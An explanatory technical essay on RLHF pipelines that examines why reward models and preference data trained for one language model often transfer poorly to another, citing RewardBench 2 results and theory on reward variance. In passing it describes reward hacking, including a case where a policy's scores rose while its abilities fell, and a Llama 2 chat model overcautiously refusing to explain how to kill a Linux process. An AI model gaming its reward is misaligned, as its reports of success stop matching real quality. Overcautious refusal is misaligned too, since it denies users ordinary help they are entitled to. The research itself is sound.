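# Why reward models and preference data are hard to reuse across alignment pipelines

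## What are the parts of an alignment pipeline, and what does reusing one mean?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model will continue almost any passage, but it will not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences.

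That further training is called post-training, and a large part of it serves alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want. Nobody can write most of those wishes down as a formula. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the example of humour. A user may want a funny reply, but no one has a criterion for funniness that a computer could optimise. People can usually tell which of two replies is funnier, though, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as three connected processes: collecting judgements, fitting a model that imitates them, and training the language model to score well according to that fitted model. It credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues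 with popularising the method, which was used at first to train agents in simulated control tasks and Atari games.

Each process produces something a developer can publish, such as a dataset or a set of trained weights, and many developers do. But a part that works well in one pipeline can help little in another, largely because of where it comes from.

### One prompt, from start to finish

Before a model can sensibly answer a prompt like "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue," developers train it to reproduce good answers to many prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose 2022 recipe became the standard, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, by Lambert's account, and Tülu 3 used about a million. The resulting model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and here the actions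 are tokens.

Next, the developers sample two answers to the prompt from the starting policy, which differ because sampling is random. Suppose answer A compares sunlight to a box of crayons, while answer B gives a correct paragraph on the scattering of short wavelengths. A person reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the verdict together make one item of preference data. The verdict records only which answer was preferred, so both might be good or both poor. In most popular open datasets, a strong language model now judges the answers instead of a person.

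The third stage turns a pile of such verdicts into a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a score. To connect scores with verdicts they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B, given prompt *x*, at

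$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *r* is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three means 95%. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset,

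$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with *y_c* the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one. A pair in the right order with a one-point gap costs 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong order costs 1.31. Only the gap enters. A developer could add ten points to every answer to a given prompt and neither the loss nor the best policy would change, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove.

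In the last stage the policy itself changes. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved: it is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. The penalty preserves variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy among the kinds of answer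 on which the reward model is accurate. Outside that region a policy can raise its score without improving, which researchers call reward hacking.

Casper and colleagues note that in practice developers usually repeat the loop several times, collecting new judgments of the improved policy's outputs. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2. By 2026, preference training is also one of several stages. Much of the newer reinforcement learning takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, but developers still use reward models trained on preferences where no such check exists.

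### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for the last stage. It samples answers from the current policy and compares their rewards with the predictions of a second learned model, the value function. It then raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. To keep each update small, it stops adjusting a token's probability once that probability has changed by a set amount since the batch was sampled. PPO takes a lot of memory and compute because the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function are all large networks.

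Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, except that the score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to write the answer. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse in several later comparisons, though it is still widely used because it is simple.

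In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. Rejection sampling selects answers the same way, but then fine-tunes the policy on them.

These methods differ in whose answers they learn from. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy data comes from other models or from people. Practitioners often also use "on-policy" for answers from an earlier checkpoint or a closely related model. PPO generates on-policy answers during training, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, which can come from any source. When someone reuses a public preference dataset, the model that wrote the answers may be unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues address this by first fine-tuning the new model on the preferred answers, so that it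 starts out closer to the dataset's source.

### Why a reward does not settle the outcome

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Some algebra turns it into −β times the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution:

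$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward, in other words, multiplies what the starting policy already does.

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to the sky question, A and B, and the reward model scores A one point higher. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. A policy that gives A half the time starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 7.4 to 1, which means it gives A 88% of the time. A policy that gives A 1% of the time starts at odds of 1 to 99 and ends up giving A about 7% of the time. Both policies have reached the optimum for the same reward model, scores and β. For the second policy to reach 88%, the reward model would have to score A about 3.3 points higher than B.

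A policy's starting probabilities still matter at the much lower values of β that developers often use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 0.05 to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. At that value, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million, so a starting probability of 1% would hardly matter. But answers run to hundreds of tokens, and small differences in token probability compound. If a policy gives the tokens of one answer half the probability, on average, that it gives the tokens of another, then after 200 tokens the odds against the first are 2 to the power of 200, a number with 61 digits. Training also stops well short of the optimum, and PPO learns only from answers the policy writes. How fast it learns depends partly on reward variance, the spread of scores over those answers.

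### What a borrower can take, and for what

"Reusing a reward model" can mean several things. The most literal is downloading the trained weights, called a checkpoint, and running them unchanged. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an ordinary option in the standard pipeline, where a developer can use a public reward model instead of training one. The developer immediately gets the original model's judgements, along with everything else fixed in the weights, including the scale of the scores and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

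A borrower can also train a new reward model on the preference data or run DPO on it directly. Either way, the borrower reuses both the verdicts and the answers they refer to, which some other model wrote. But the new reward model can start from the borrower's own language model.

The loosest form of reuse is to follow a recipe, meaning the data, code and settings needed to train the weights again. If the recipe uses answers from the policy being trained, whoever follows it samples new answers and has them judged. Lambert, who helped create Tülu 3, reports that its recipe has worked on Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM models. Malik and colleagues, including Lambert, recommend that anyone choosing a reward model for PPO from a leaderboard use the top model's recipe rather than its checkpoint.

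Their advice is different for best-of-N sampling, where they think a benchmark score is a reasonable guide to choosing an existing checkpoint. Best-of-N demands much less of a reward model than policy training does, because the model only has to rank a good answer first among answers that already exist. The size of its lead does not matter, and a mistake affects only one reply. In training, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order, and the policy keeps shifting towards whatever scores well, so the same mistake can shape thousands of later answers. As Razin and colleagues point out, the text differs too, because policy training applies the reward model only to training prompts and to answers from the current policy, whereas best-of-N applies it to whatever users ask.

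Ranking still depends partly on the policy, because even a perfect reward model can only pick answer A if the policy produces it. In 16 draws, a policy that gives answer A half the time will almost certainly produce it at least once, while one that gives it 1% of the time will do so in about 15% of cases.

### The case for interchangeable parts

People who reuse these parts hope that they are modular, so that a reward model or dataset that works well in one pipeline will work well in the next. This is plausible because a reward model takes in a prompt and an answer, and nothing in its definition depends on who or what wrote the answer. Chaudhari and colleagues set out the two assumptions behind RLHF, that a reward function can express what the user wants and that a neural network can approximate that function. If both held everywhere, a good reward model would represent what people want regardless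 of which policy was being trained, and any policy could learn from it. The policies would still reach different results, as with the 88% and the 7%, but all of them would improve.

Reuse also saves money and time. Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs about 500,000 dollars and typically delivers data over six weeks, and expects a team to throw away much of the early data. Many newcomers therefore rely instead on judgements from AI models or a reward model that someone else has trained. Sharing also lets one group work on reward models and another on the benchmarks that compare them (Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models), without either running a whole pipeline.

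Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose details of their RLHF training so that outsiders can audit it. A separate reward model is easier to audit than preferences trained directly into a policy's weights, because an auditor can give it chosen pairs of answers and see which it scores higher.

The parts of the standard pipeline were not designed to be interchangeable, though. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues describe, one fine-tuned model writes the answers that people judge, often provides the reward model's initial weights, and is the fixed reference from which the KL penalty measures the policy's distance. A reward model from another developer's pipeline will usually have been trained on a different model's answers and started from a different model's weights. The KL penalty will then keep the policy close to a model that was not used to build the reward model.

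## Does a reward model built from one language model train another equally well?

Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models. The three reward models that scored highest on a benchmark gave poor results in training, and they were the only ones built from a language model outside the policy's lineage. The policy and all 17 reward models have about 8 billion parameters.

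### Seventeen reward models and one policy

The benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For most prompts, a reward model scores four answers, only one of them right, and gets credit if it scores the right one highest. Guessing would earn about 25%. The final score is the unweighted average over the six areas.

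Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, preference data and training settings, and selected 17 of them for PPO. Every PPO run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which has had only supervised fine-tuning, and used prompts from Tülu 3's preference dataset, with β set to 0.05. They measured each policy's average score on nine tests from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite. The starting policy averages 54.1 on these tests. Tülu 3 8B DPO, a published model trained on the Tülu preference data with DPO, averages 60.3.

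Fourteen of the reward models started from a checkpoint in Tülu 3's post-training line, either the starting policy itself or the final version after reinforcement learning. These reward models are matched to the policy. Malik and colleagues call them "on policy", which is easy to confuse with on-policy data. The other three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained model. The preference data came from the Tülu mix, about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, about 80,000 pairs from existing public datasets.

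| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, final | Skywork + Tülu | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork + Tülu | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | Skywork + Tülu | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
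| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels flipped | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels flipped | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tülu | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tülu | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
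| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

The nine matched reward models at the top of the table produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about the same as DPO. The reward models' own benchmark scores range more widely, from 49.8 to 68.7, but within this group a higher benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 picks a wrong answer about half the time, yet its policy scored 60.2. Malik and colleagues note that Hamish Ivison and colleagues had seen a similar levelling-off in 2024.

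The three Llama-based reward models have the best benchmark scores in the table, 69.4 to 72.9, but the policies trained with them finished at only 54.5 to 56.4. They gained 0.4 to 2.3 points over the starting policy, against 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine matched models. Malik and colleagues got about the same small gain from two matched reward models they had deliberately spoiled by flipping preference labels, one of which scores slightly below chance on the benchmark. Without all three spoiled models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7 across the remaining 14. That figure depends heavily on which models Malik and colleagues included, but the reward model with the highest benchmark score in this set produced the worst PPO result of the 14.

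Most comparisons in the table change several things at once, but a few rows differ only in the base model, and these are the best evidence in the study. With the Tülu data, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and one pass over the data, two Tülu-based reward models gave 59.5 and 60.3, while the Llama-based one gave 56.4. With both datasets and the same settings, the Tülu-based model gave 60.4 and two Llama-based models gave 54.5 and 55.8. Repeats with identical settings, which presumably differ only in random seed, were 0.8 and 1.3 points apart. The gaps of three to six points between base models are well above that, although two pairs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

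Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B both come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and share its architecture and tokenizer. They differ only in post-training, so whatever makes one a worse starting point for a reward model than the other must have arisen there. Two reward models started from the final Tülu 3 checkpoint, which had been through DPO and reinforcement learning, and did as well as those that started from the policy itself, so the starting checkpoint doesn't have to match the policy exactly.

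The bottom two rows show a smaller drop, to 57.0 and 58.5, for matched reward models trained only on Skywork data. Malik and colleagues attribute this drop to PPO using prompts from the Tülu mix, which these reward models were not trained on. This is plausible, but the Tülu mix is also more than three times as large as the Skywork data, and some of its answers came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, so a reward model trained on it had been trained on the policy's own outputs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. However, familiar prompts were not enough to prevent the larger drop with the Llama-based models, since all three had been trained on the Tülu mix.

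### The same reward models in best-of-16

Malik and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. They had Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall, instruction following, general reasoning and chat. Each reward model picked the best of the 16, and they scored its picks. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 score was 0.87.

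Here the three Llama-based models come first of the 17, with 54.7 to 56.4. The best matched model reached 53.8. (These figures average a different set of tests from the PPO column, so only the order can be compared between the two.)

PPO started from the same model that wrote the 16 answers. The Llama-based reward models could therefore distinguish good answers from bad ones written by this policy, at least on those tests, and they did so slightly better than the matched models. The problem in PPO must come from something that best-of-16 does not test, such as the size of the gaps between scores, the training prompts, or the answers a policy writes once it has started to change.

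The choice of generator probably raised the correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but found that so many of their 16 answers were right that choosing among them revealed little about the reward model. The 0.87 correlation therefore holds for a fairly weak generator, and a benchmark score is likely to be a poorer guide to best-of-N results on tasks that a strong model mostly gets right.

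### How much one experiment can carry

Our main reservation about the PPO result is that Malik and colleagues used only one starting policy. The table may show that mismatched reward models train a policy badly, or that reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct do badly in PPO whatever the policy. Telling these apart would require running the experiment the other way round, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy and reward models from both lines. If the Llama-based reward models then won, that would show that the match between policy and reward model matters. The best-of-16 result is weak evidence against the second explanation, because the Llama-based reward models work well there, but it cannot rule it out.

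The mismatched group is also small, with three reward models from a single base. Malik and colleagues restricted PPO to reward models with the policy's own tokenizer because using a different one is complicated to implement. They had trained reward models on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct that scored up to 73.3 on the benchmark, but did not use them in PPO. The experiment therefore covers a mild mismatch between closely related models and provides no direct evidence about a reward model from a different family. It also does not include a reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the model both were built from, which would have helped to show whether Meta's post-training hurts or Tülu's helps.

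Each PPO figure is the score of the best intermediate checkpoint across a range of settings. Early checkpoints usually stay close to the starting policy, so a run that went wrong later can still have a reported score near 54. The Llama-based results may therefore overstate how well training went.

The KL penalty could also affect the comparison, because the formula for the best policy divides the reward by β. If the Llama-based reward models spread their scores more narrowly than the others, β = 0.05 would restrict the policies trained on them more, and the comparison would partly reflect the scale of the scores. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they reran these reward models with β = 0.0325, but that change only compensates for score differences about a third narrower. Reward models can differ in scale by more than that. Testing a wider range of β values, or first putting the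 scores on a common scale, would have settled the question.

Malik and colleagues also scored the same 17 reward models on the original RewardBench and three other tests, and the Llama-based models did well there too. On the original RewardBench, for example, the Llama-based models scored 88.6 to 89.3, against 76.2 to 85.9 for the nine good matched models. This shows that the problem is not peculiar to RewardBench 2. But it is weaker evidence than a second experiment would be, because the PPO runs are the same ones and the benchmarks largely agree with one another, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 over these reward models.

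We think the result is good evidence that the language model a reward model is built from can matter a great deal, even when choosing between closely related models, but much weaker evidence that this holds in general.

### The objective mismatch argument

Two years before RewardBench 2, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argued in *The Alignment Ceiling* that something of this kind should be expected. They describe RLHF as three activities with separate goals. The reward model is trained to predict preferences, the policy is trained to raise the reward score, and evaluation measures whether the final model is good. Nothing in the mathematics connects these goals, though people tend to assume that success at one carries over to the next. Lambert and Calandra call this disconnect objective mismatch.

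The term "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then uses the predictions to choose what to do. The agent learns to make predictions that are accurate on average, but it needs them to be accurate in the situations that matter for its task, so a model that is more accurate on average can lead to worse control. Lambert and Calandra think the problem is harder in RLHF because the reward model learns from a closed set of preferences that may not resemble what users ask for, and the environment provides no true reward to correct it.

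The loss function from the previous section does not include the policy that the reward model will later train, so two reward models can reach the same loss and still disagree about anything that policy writes. Lambert and Calandra add that reward models in practice agree with held-out preferences only 60 to 75% of the time, so two equally accurate models can make very different mistakes. They give the example of a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process. A model can fail this way even when each stage of its training looks successful on its own measure.

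*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no experiments. It gives a reason to expect that benchmark scores won't match training results, but no reason to expect the mismatch to depend on which language model the reward model was built from. Lambert and Calandra argue that DPO removes the gap between reward model and policy by making them one model, but leaves the gap between training and evaluation unchanged.

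### What benchmark makers and model builders found in 2024

A year later, the published evidence was thin and mixed. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and the wrong answers, so that a reward model could not simply favour the stronger writer. The abstract describes a strong correlation with the performance of trained policies, but the body of the paper calls it moderate and gives it as 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. For the original RewardBench, the paper reports a correlation of 0.21, with a p-value of 0.51.

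Both figures come from four reward models in the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on a different dataset, and from policies that started from a 13-billion-parameter model. The p-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably four models on three kinds of task, which are not all independent. Liu and colleagues also used one version of their accuracy score for mathematics and safety and another for code. They give reasons for this, but the choice matters with so little data. Because the four reward models came from one series and differed in their training data, the test was not set up to reveal an effect of the base model.

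The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares four reward models of 70 to 340 billion parameters on several benchmarks and finds that the winner varies. Athene-RM-70B, for instance, came first on RMB and last on RewardBench. The team warned that tuning a reward model to a single benchmark invites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. It also wrote that, in its repeated training runs, a higher benchmark score did not necessarily go with a better policy. The team gives no figures for this, so outsiders can't check it, but it was training models of up to 72 billion parameters, well above the scale of the academic studies.

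### Later tests with more policies

The closest later study is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026). They trained four starting policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with each of 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They ran every pairing three times with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. They measured improvement with a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human preference. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

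Unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the weak correlation, because Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts that they used for training. Nor can a disagreement about what counts as good, because they judged both the reward models and the policies by the same standard. They saw similar trends when they took accuracy from RewardBench 2, changed the training prompts, used a different stand-in for human preference, or had a GPT model judge the policies' answers.

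They also tried to build a better predictor by bringing the policy into the measurement. Ordinary accuracy gives credit when the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. Their "harm-aware" version gives credit when

$$r(x,y_r) < \max\{\, r(x,y_c),\; \bar V(x) \,\}$$

where V̄(x) is the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to prompt *x*. A mistake therefore counts only if the rejected answer also scores above that average. The reason is that algorithms of this type generally push down answers that score below average, so the policy is unlikely to be drawn to a bad answer that scores below it. The same reward model can now get different marks for different policies. This version usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, which supports the idea that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy. It still did not reach 0.4. Giving more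 weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not help consistently.

Shang and colleagues' study supports Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a poor guide to training results. It does not settle the role of ancestry, because Shang and colleagues did not sort their reward models into matched and mismatched ones.

One result suggests that ancestry does not always dominate. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used the same starting policy as Malik and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B SFT, and also 17 reward models, this time with varied base models. It trained the policy with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of learning a value function. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark of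 cultural awareness explained more than 60%, even though that benchmark ignores ancestry. But if most of the 17 reward models came from outside the Tülu line, the mismatch would hold them back equally, and a benchmark could still rank them correctly.

We also discount this kind of figure somewhat. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, likewise reports a much higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve, and Liu and colleagues reported something similar for theirs in 2024. In each case, the people who built the benchmark also chose the training runs and tests it had to predict. A benchmark close to the intended use may well predict better than a general one, but so far this claim has come only from people comparing their own benchmark with others.

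### Larger reward models

Evidence above 8 billion parameters is scarcer and less controlled. *R-Align* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of returning only a number. They perform about equally well on three reward benchmarks, and reward rose steadily when training with either. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with the larger RRM-32B got much worse. This is a clear case of reward hacking that the benchmark scores did not predict. However, it comes from a single pair of reward models, which differ in more than the language models they were built from.

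*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is the best counterexample to a strict rule that a reward model must match the policy it trains. Nvidia used a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. It had fine-tuned those policies largely on answers from DeepSeek's models, so the reward model came from outside their post-training line, but it still worked very well. On ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter policy rose from 76.9 to 93.1 and a dedicated reasoning model with 8 billion parameters rose from 71.7 to 89.9. Coding scores also rose, although the training prompts contained no code. The exception was IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 66.3 to 45.5, which Nvidia attributes partly to a conflict between what the reward model scores highly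 and what the test requires.

Two features of this pipeline may have compensated for a mismatch. The reward model was five to nine times the size of the policies, and the team reports that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better, while smaller ones were more influenced by style. The team also took its training prompts from the reward model's own preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or led to collapse. That finding fits the drop that Malik and colleagues saw with Skywork-only reward models. In the team's experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best. The 8-billion-parameter results had suggested a similar pattern, in which a very low score was a sign of trouble but scores above some level were no longer a useful guide.

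Nvidia's team did not train the same policies with a matched reward model, so nobody knows whether one would have done even better. Malik and colleagues' comparison held the data fixed and changed only the reward model's base. No published experiment seems to have repeated it on a larger model or on more than one policy.

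## Why can an accurate reward model fail to improve a particular policy?

The Llama-based reward models that Malik and colleagues tested were good at picking out the Tülu policy's best answers, yet PPO training with them improved the policy only slightly. Razin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how this can happen. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers that a particular policy is likely to write, which leaves the policy very little signal to learn from. Their experiments use policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion.

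### Accuracy and reward variance

The theory assumes a true reward, *r_G*, that captures what people want and that the reward model *r* approximates. Accuracy on a prompt *x* is the share of answer pairs that the two put in the same order:

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,\,y'\}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, so a model that scores three answers 1, 0.5 and 0 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 0.002, 0.001 and 0.

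Reward variance measures the gaps that accuracy ignores, and it measures them on the answers of one policy, π:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy, so a large gap between two answers that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to it.

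Variance matters because of how policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, RLOO and GRPO, change the policy's weights θ. Leaving aside the KL penalty, they move the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. Each answer pulls on the weights in proportion to how far it scores above or below that average. If all the likely answers score about the same, every pull is weak. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient cannot exceed the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square length of the other factor. The KL penalty adds no push of its own at the start, since its gradient is zero at the starting policy. The training objective is then nearly flat around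 the point where training begins.

In the extreme case, where answers are simply right or wrong, a prompt contributes no gradient if all the policy's answers to it receive the same reward. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) considers a policy that gets a prompt right with probability *p* and writes *G* answers to it. All of them receive the same reward with probability *pᴳ* + (1 − *p*)*ᴳ*, which is 92% for eight answers and a 1% success rate.

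### A limit on the speed of training

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin and colleagues rule this out. They show that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot recover fast. Their Theorem 1 turns this into a minimum training time. Let *t* be the time until the policy's average reward on some prompt has risen by a chosen amount. Then

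$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

with the average taken over the training prompts and the variance measured on the starting policy. The result holds whichever reward one uses to measure the rise, including the true one, and with or without a KL penalty. The factor *C* depends on the size of the rise, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. It shrinks with the square of the answer length, so for real models the bound is far too loose to predict a training time. It is more useful for the direction of the effect.

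The theorem limits how fast a policy can improve, but high variance does not guarantee that the policy will improve that fast. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves a partial converse for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm. It shows that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to that prompt's reward variance.

Suppose a reward model correctly ranks three answers, scoring the great one 1, the mediocre one 0.05 and the poor one 0. Policy A writes the great answer half the time and the poor one half the time, so its average score is 0.5 and its reward variance is 0.25. Policy B writes the mediocre answer half the time and the poor one half the time, so its average is 0.025 and its variance is 0.000625. The reward model is perfectly accurate for both policies, but policy A's reward variance is 400 times policy B's.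 The minimum training time scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so it is about seven times as long for policy B, other terms being equal. For the simplified policies in Razin and colleagues' other theorems, the exponent is −1/2 and the factor is 20.

Policy B is in this position because it never writes the great answer. If it wrote it 1% of the time and still split the rest evenly, its variance would rise to about 0.010, sixteen times its current value. How quickly a borrowed reward model can improve a policy may therefore depend heavily on answers the policy writes only once in a hundred attempts.

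### What the theory says about accuracy and about borrowing

By Theorem 2, accuracy alone does not determine how fast the true reward rises. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given rise takes arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible answers, with which the same rise takes a time of the order of 1/π(*y*). Here *y* is one particular good answer, and π(*y*) is the probability that the starting policy gives it.

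The slow reward model ranks all answers correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to produce, so by Theorem 1 training takes a long time. The fast one scores the good answer far above all the others but ranks the others in entirely the wrong order. With a thousand possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy quickly learns to give the good answer. A fuller version of the theorem allows almost any two accuracy levels, so the more accurate reward model can also be the fast one. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training.

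Theorem 3 bears most directly on reuse. It considers two good answers, *y* and *y′*, and two reward models. The first gives *y* a score of 1 and every other answer −1, and the second does the same for *y′*. Some policies already write *y* fairly often but almost never write *y′*, while others do the reverse. All of them start with the same average true reward. The first reward model quickly improves the policies that already write *y*. It gives nearly every answer from the other policies the same score of −1, so they can take arbitrarily long to improve. If a policy writes the favoured answer once in 10,000 attempts, for example, the reward variance is at most 0.0008. With the second reward model, the results are reversed.

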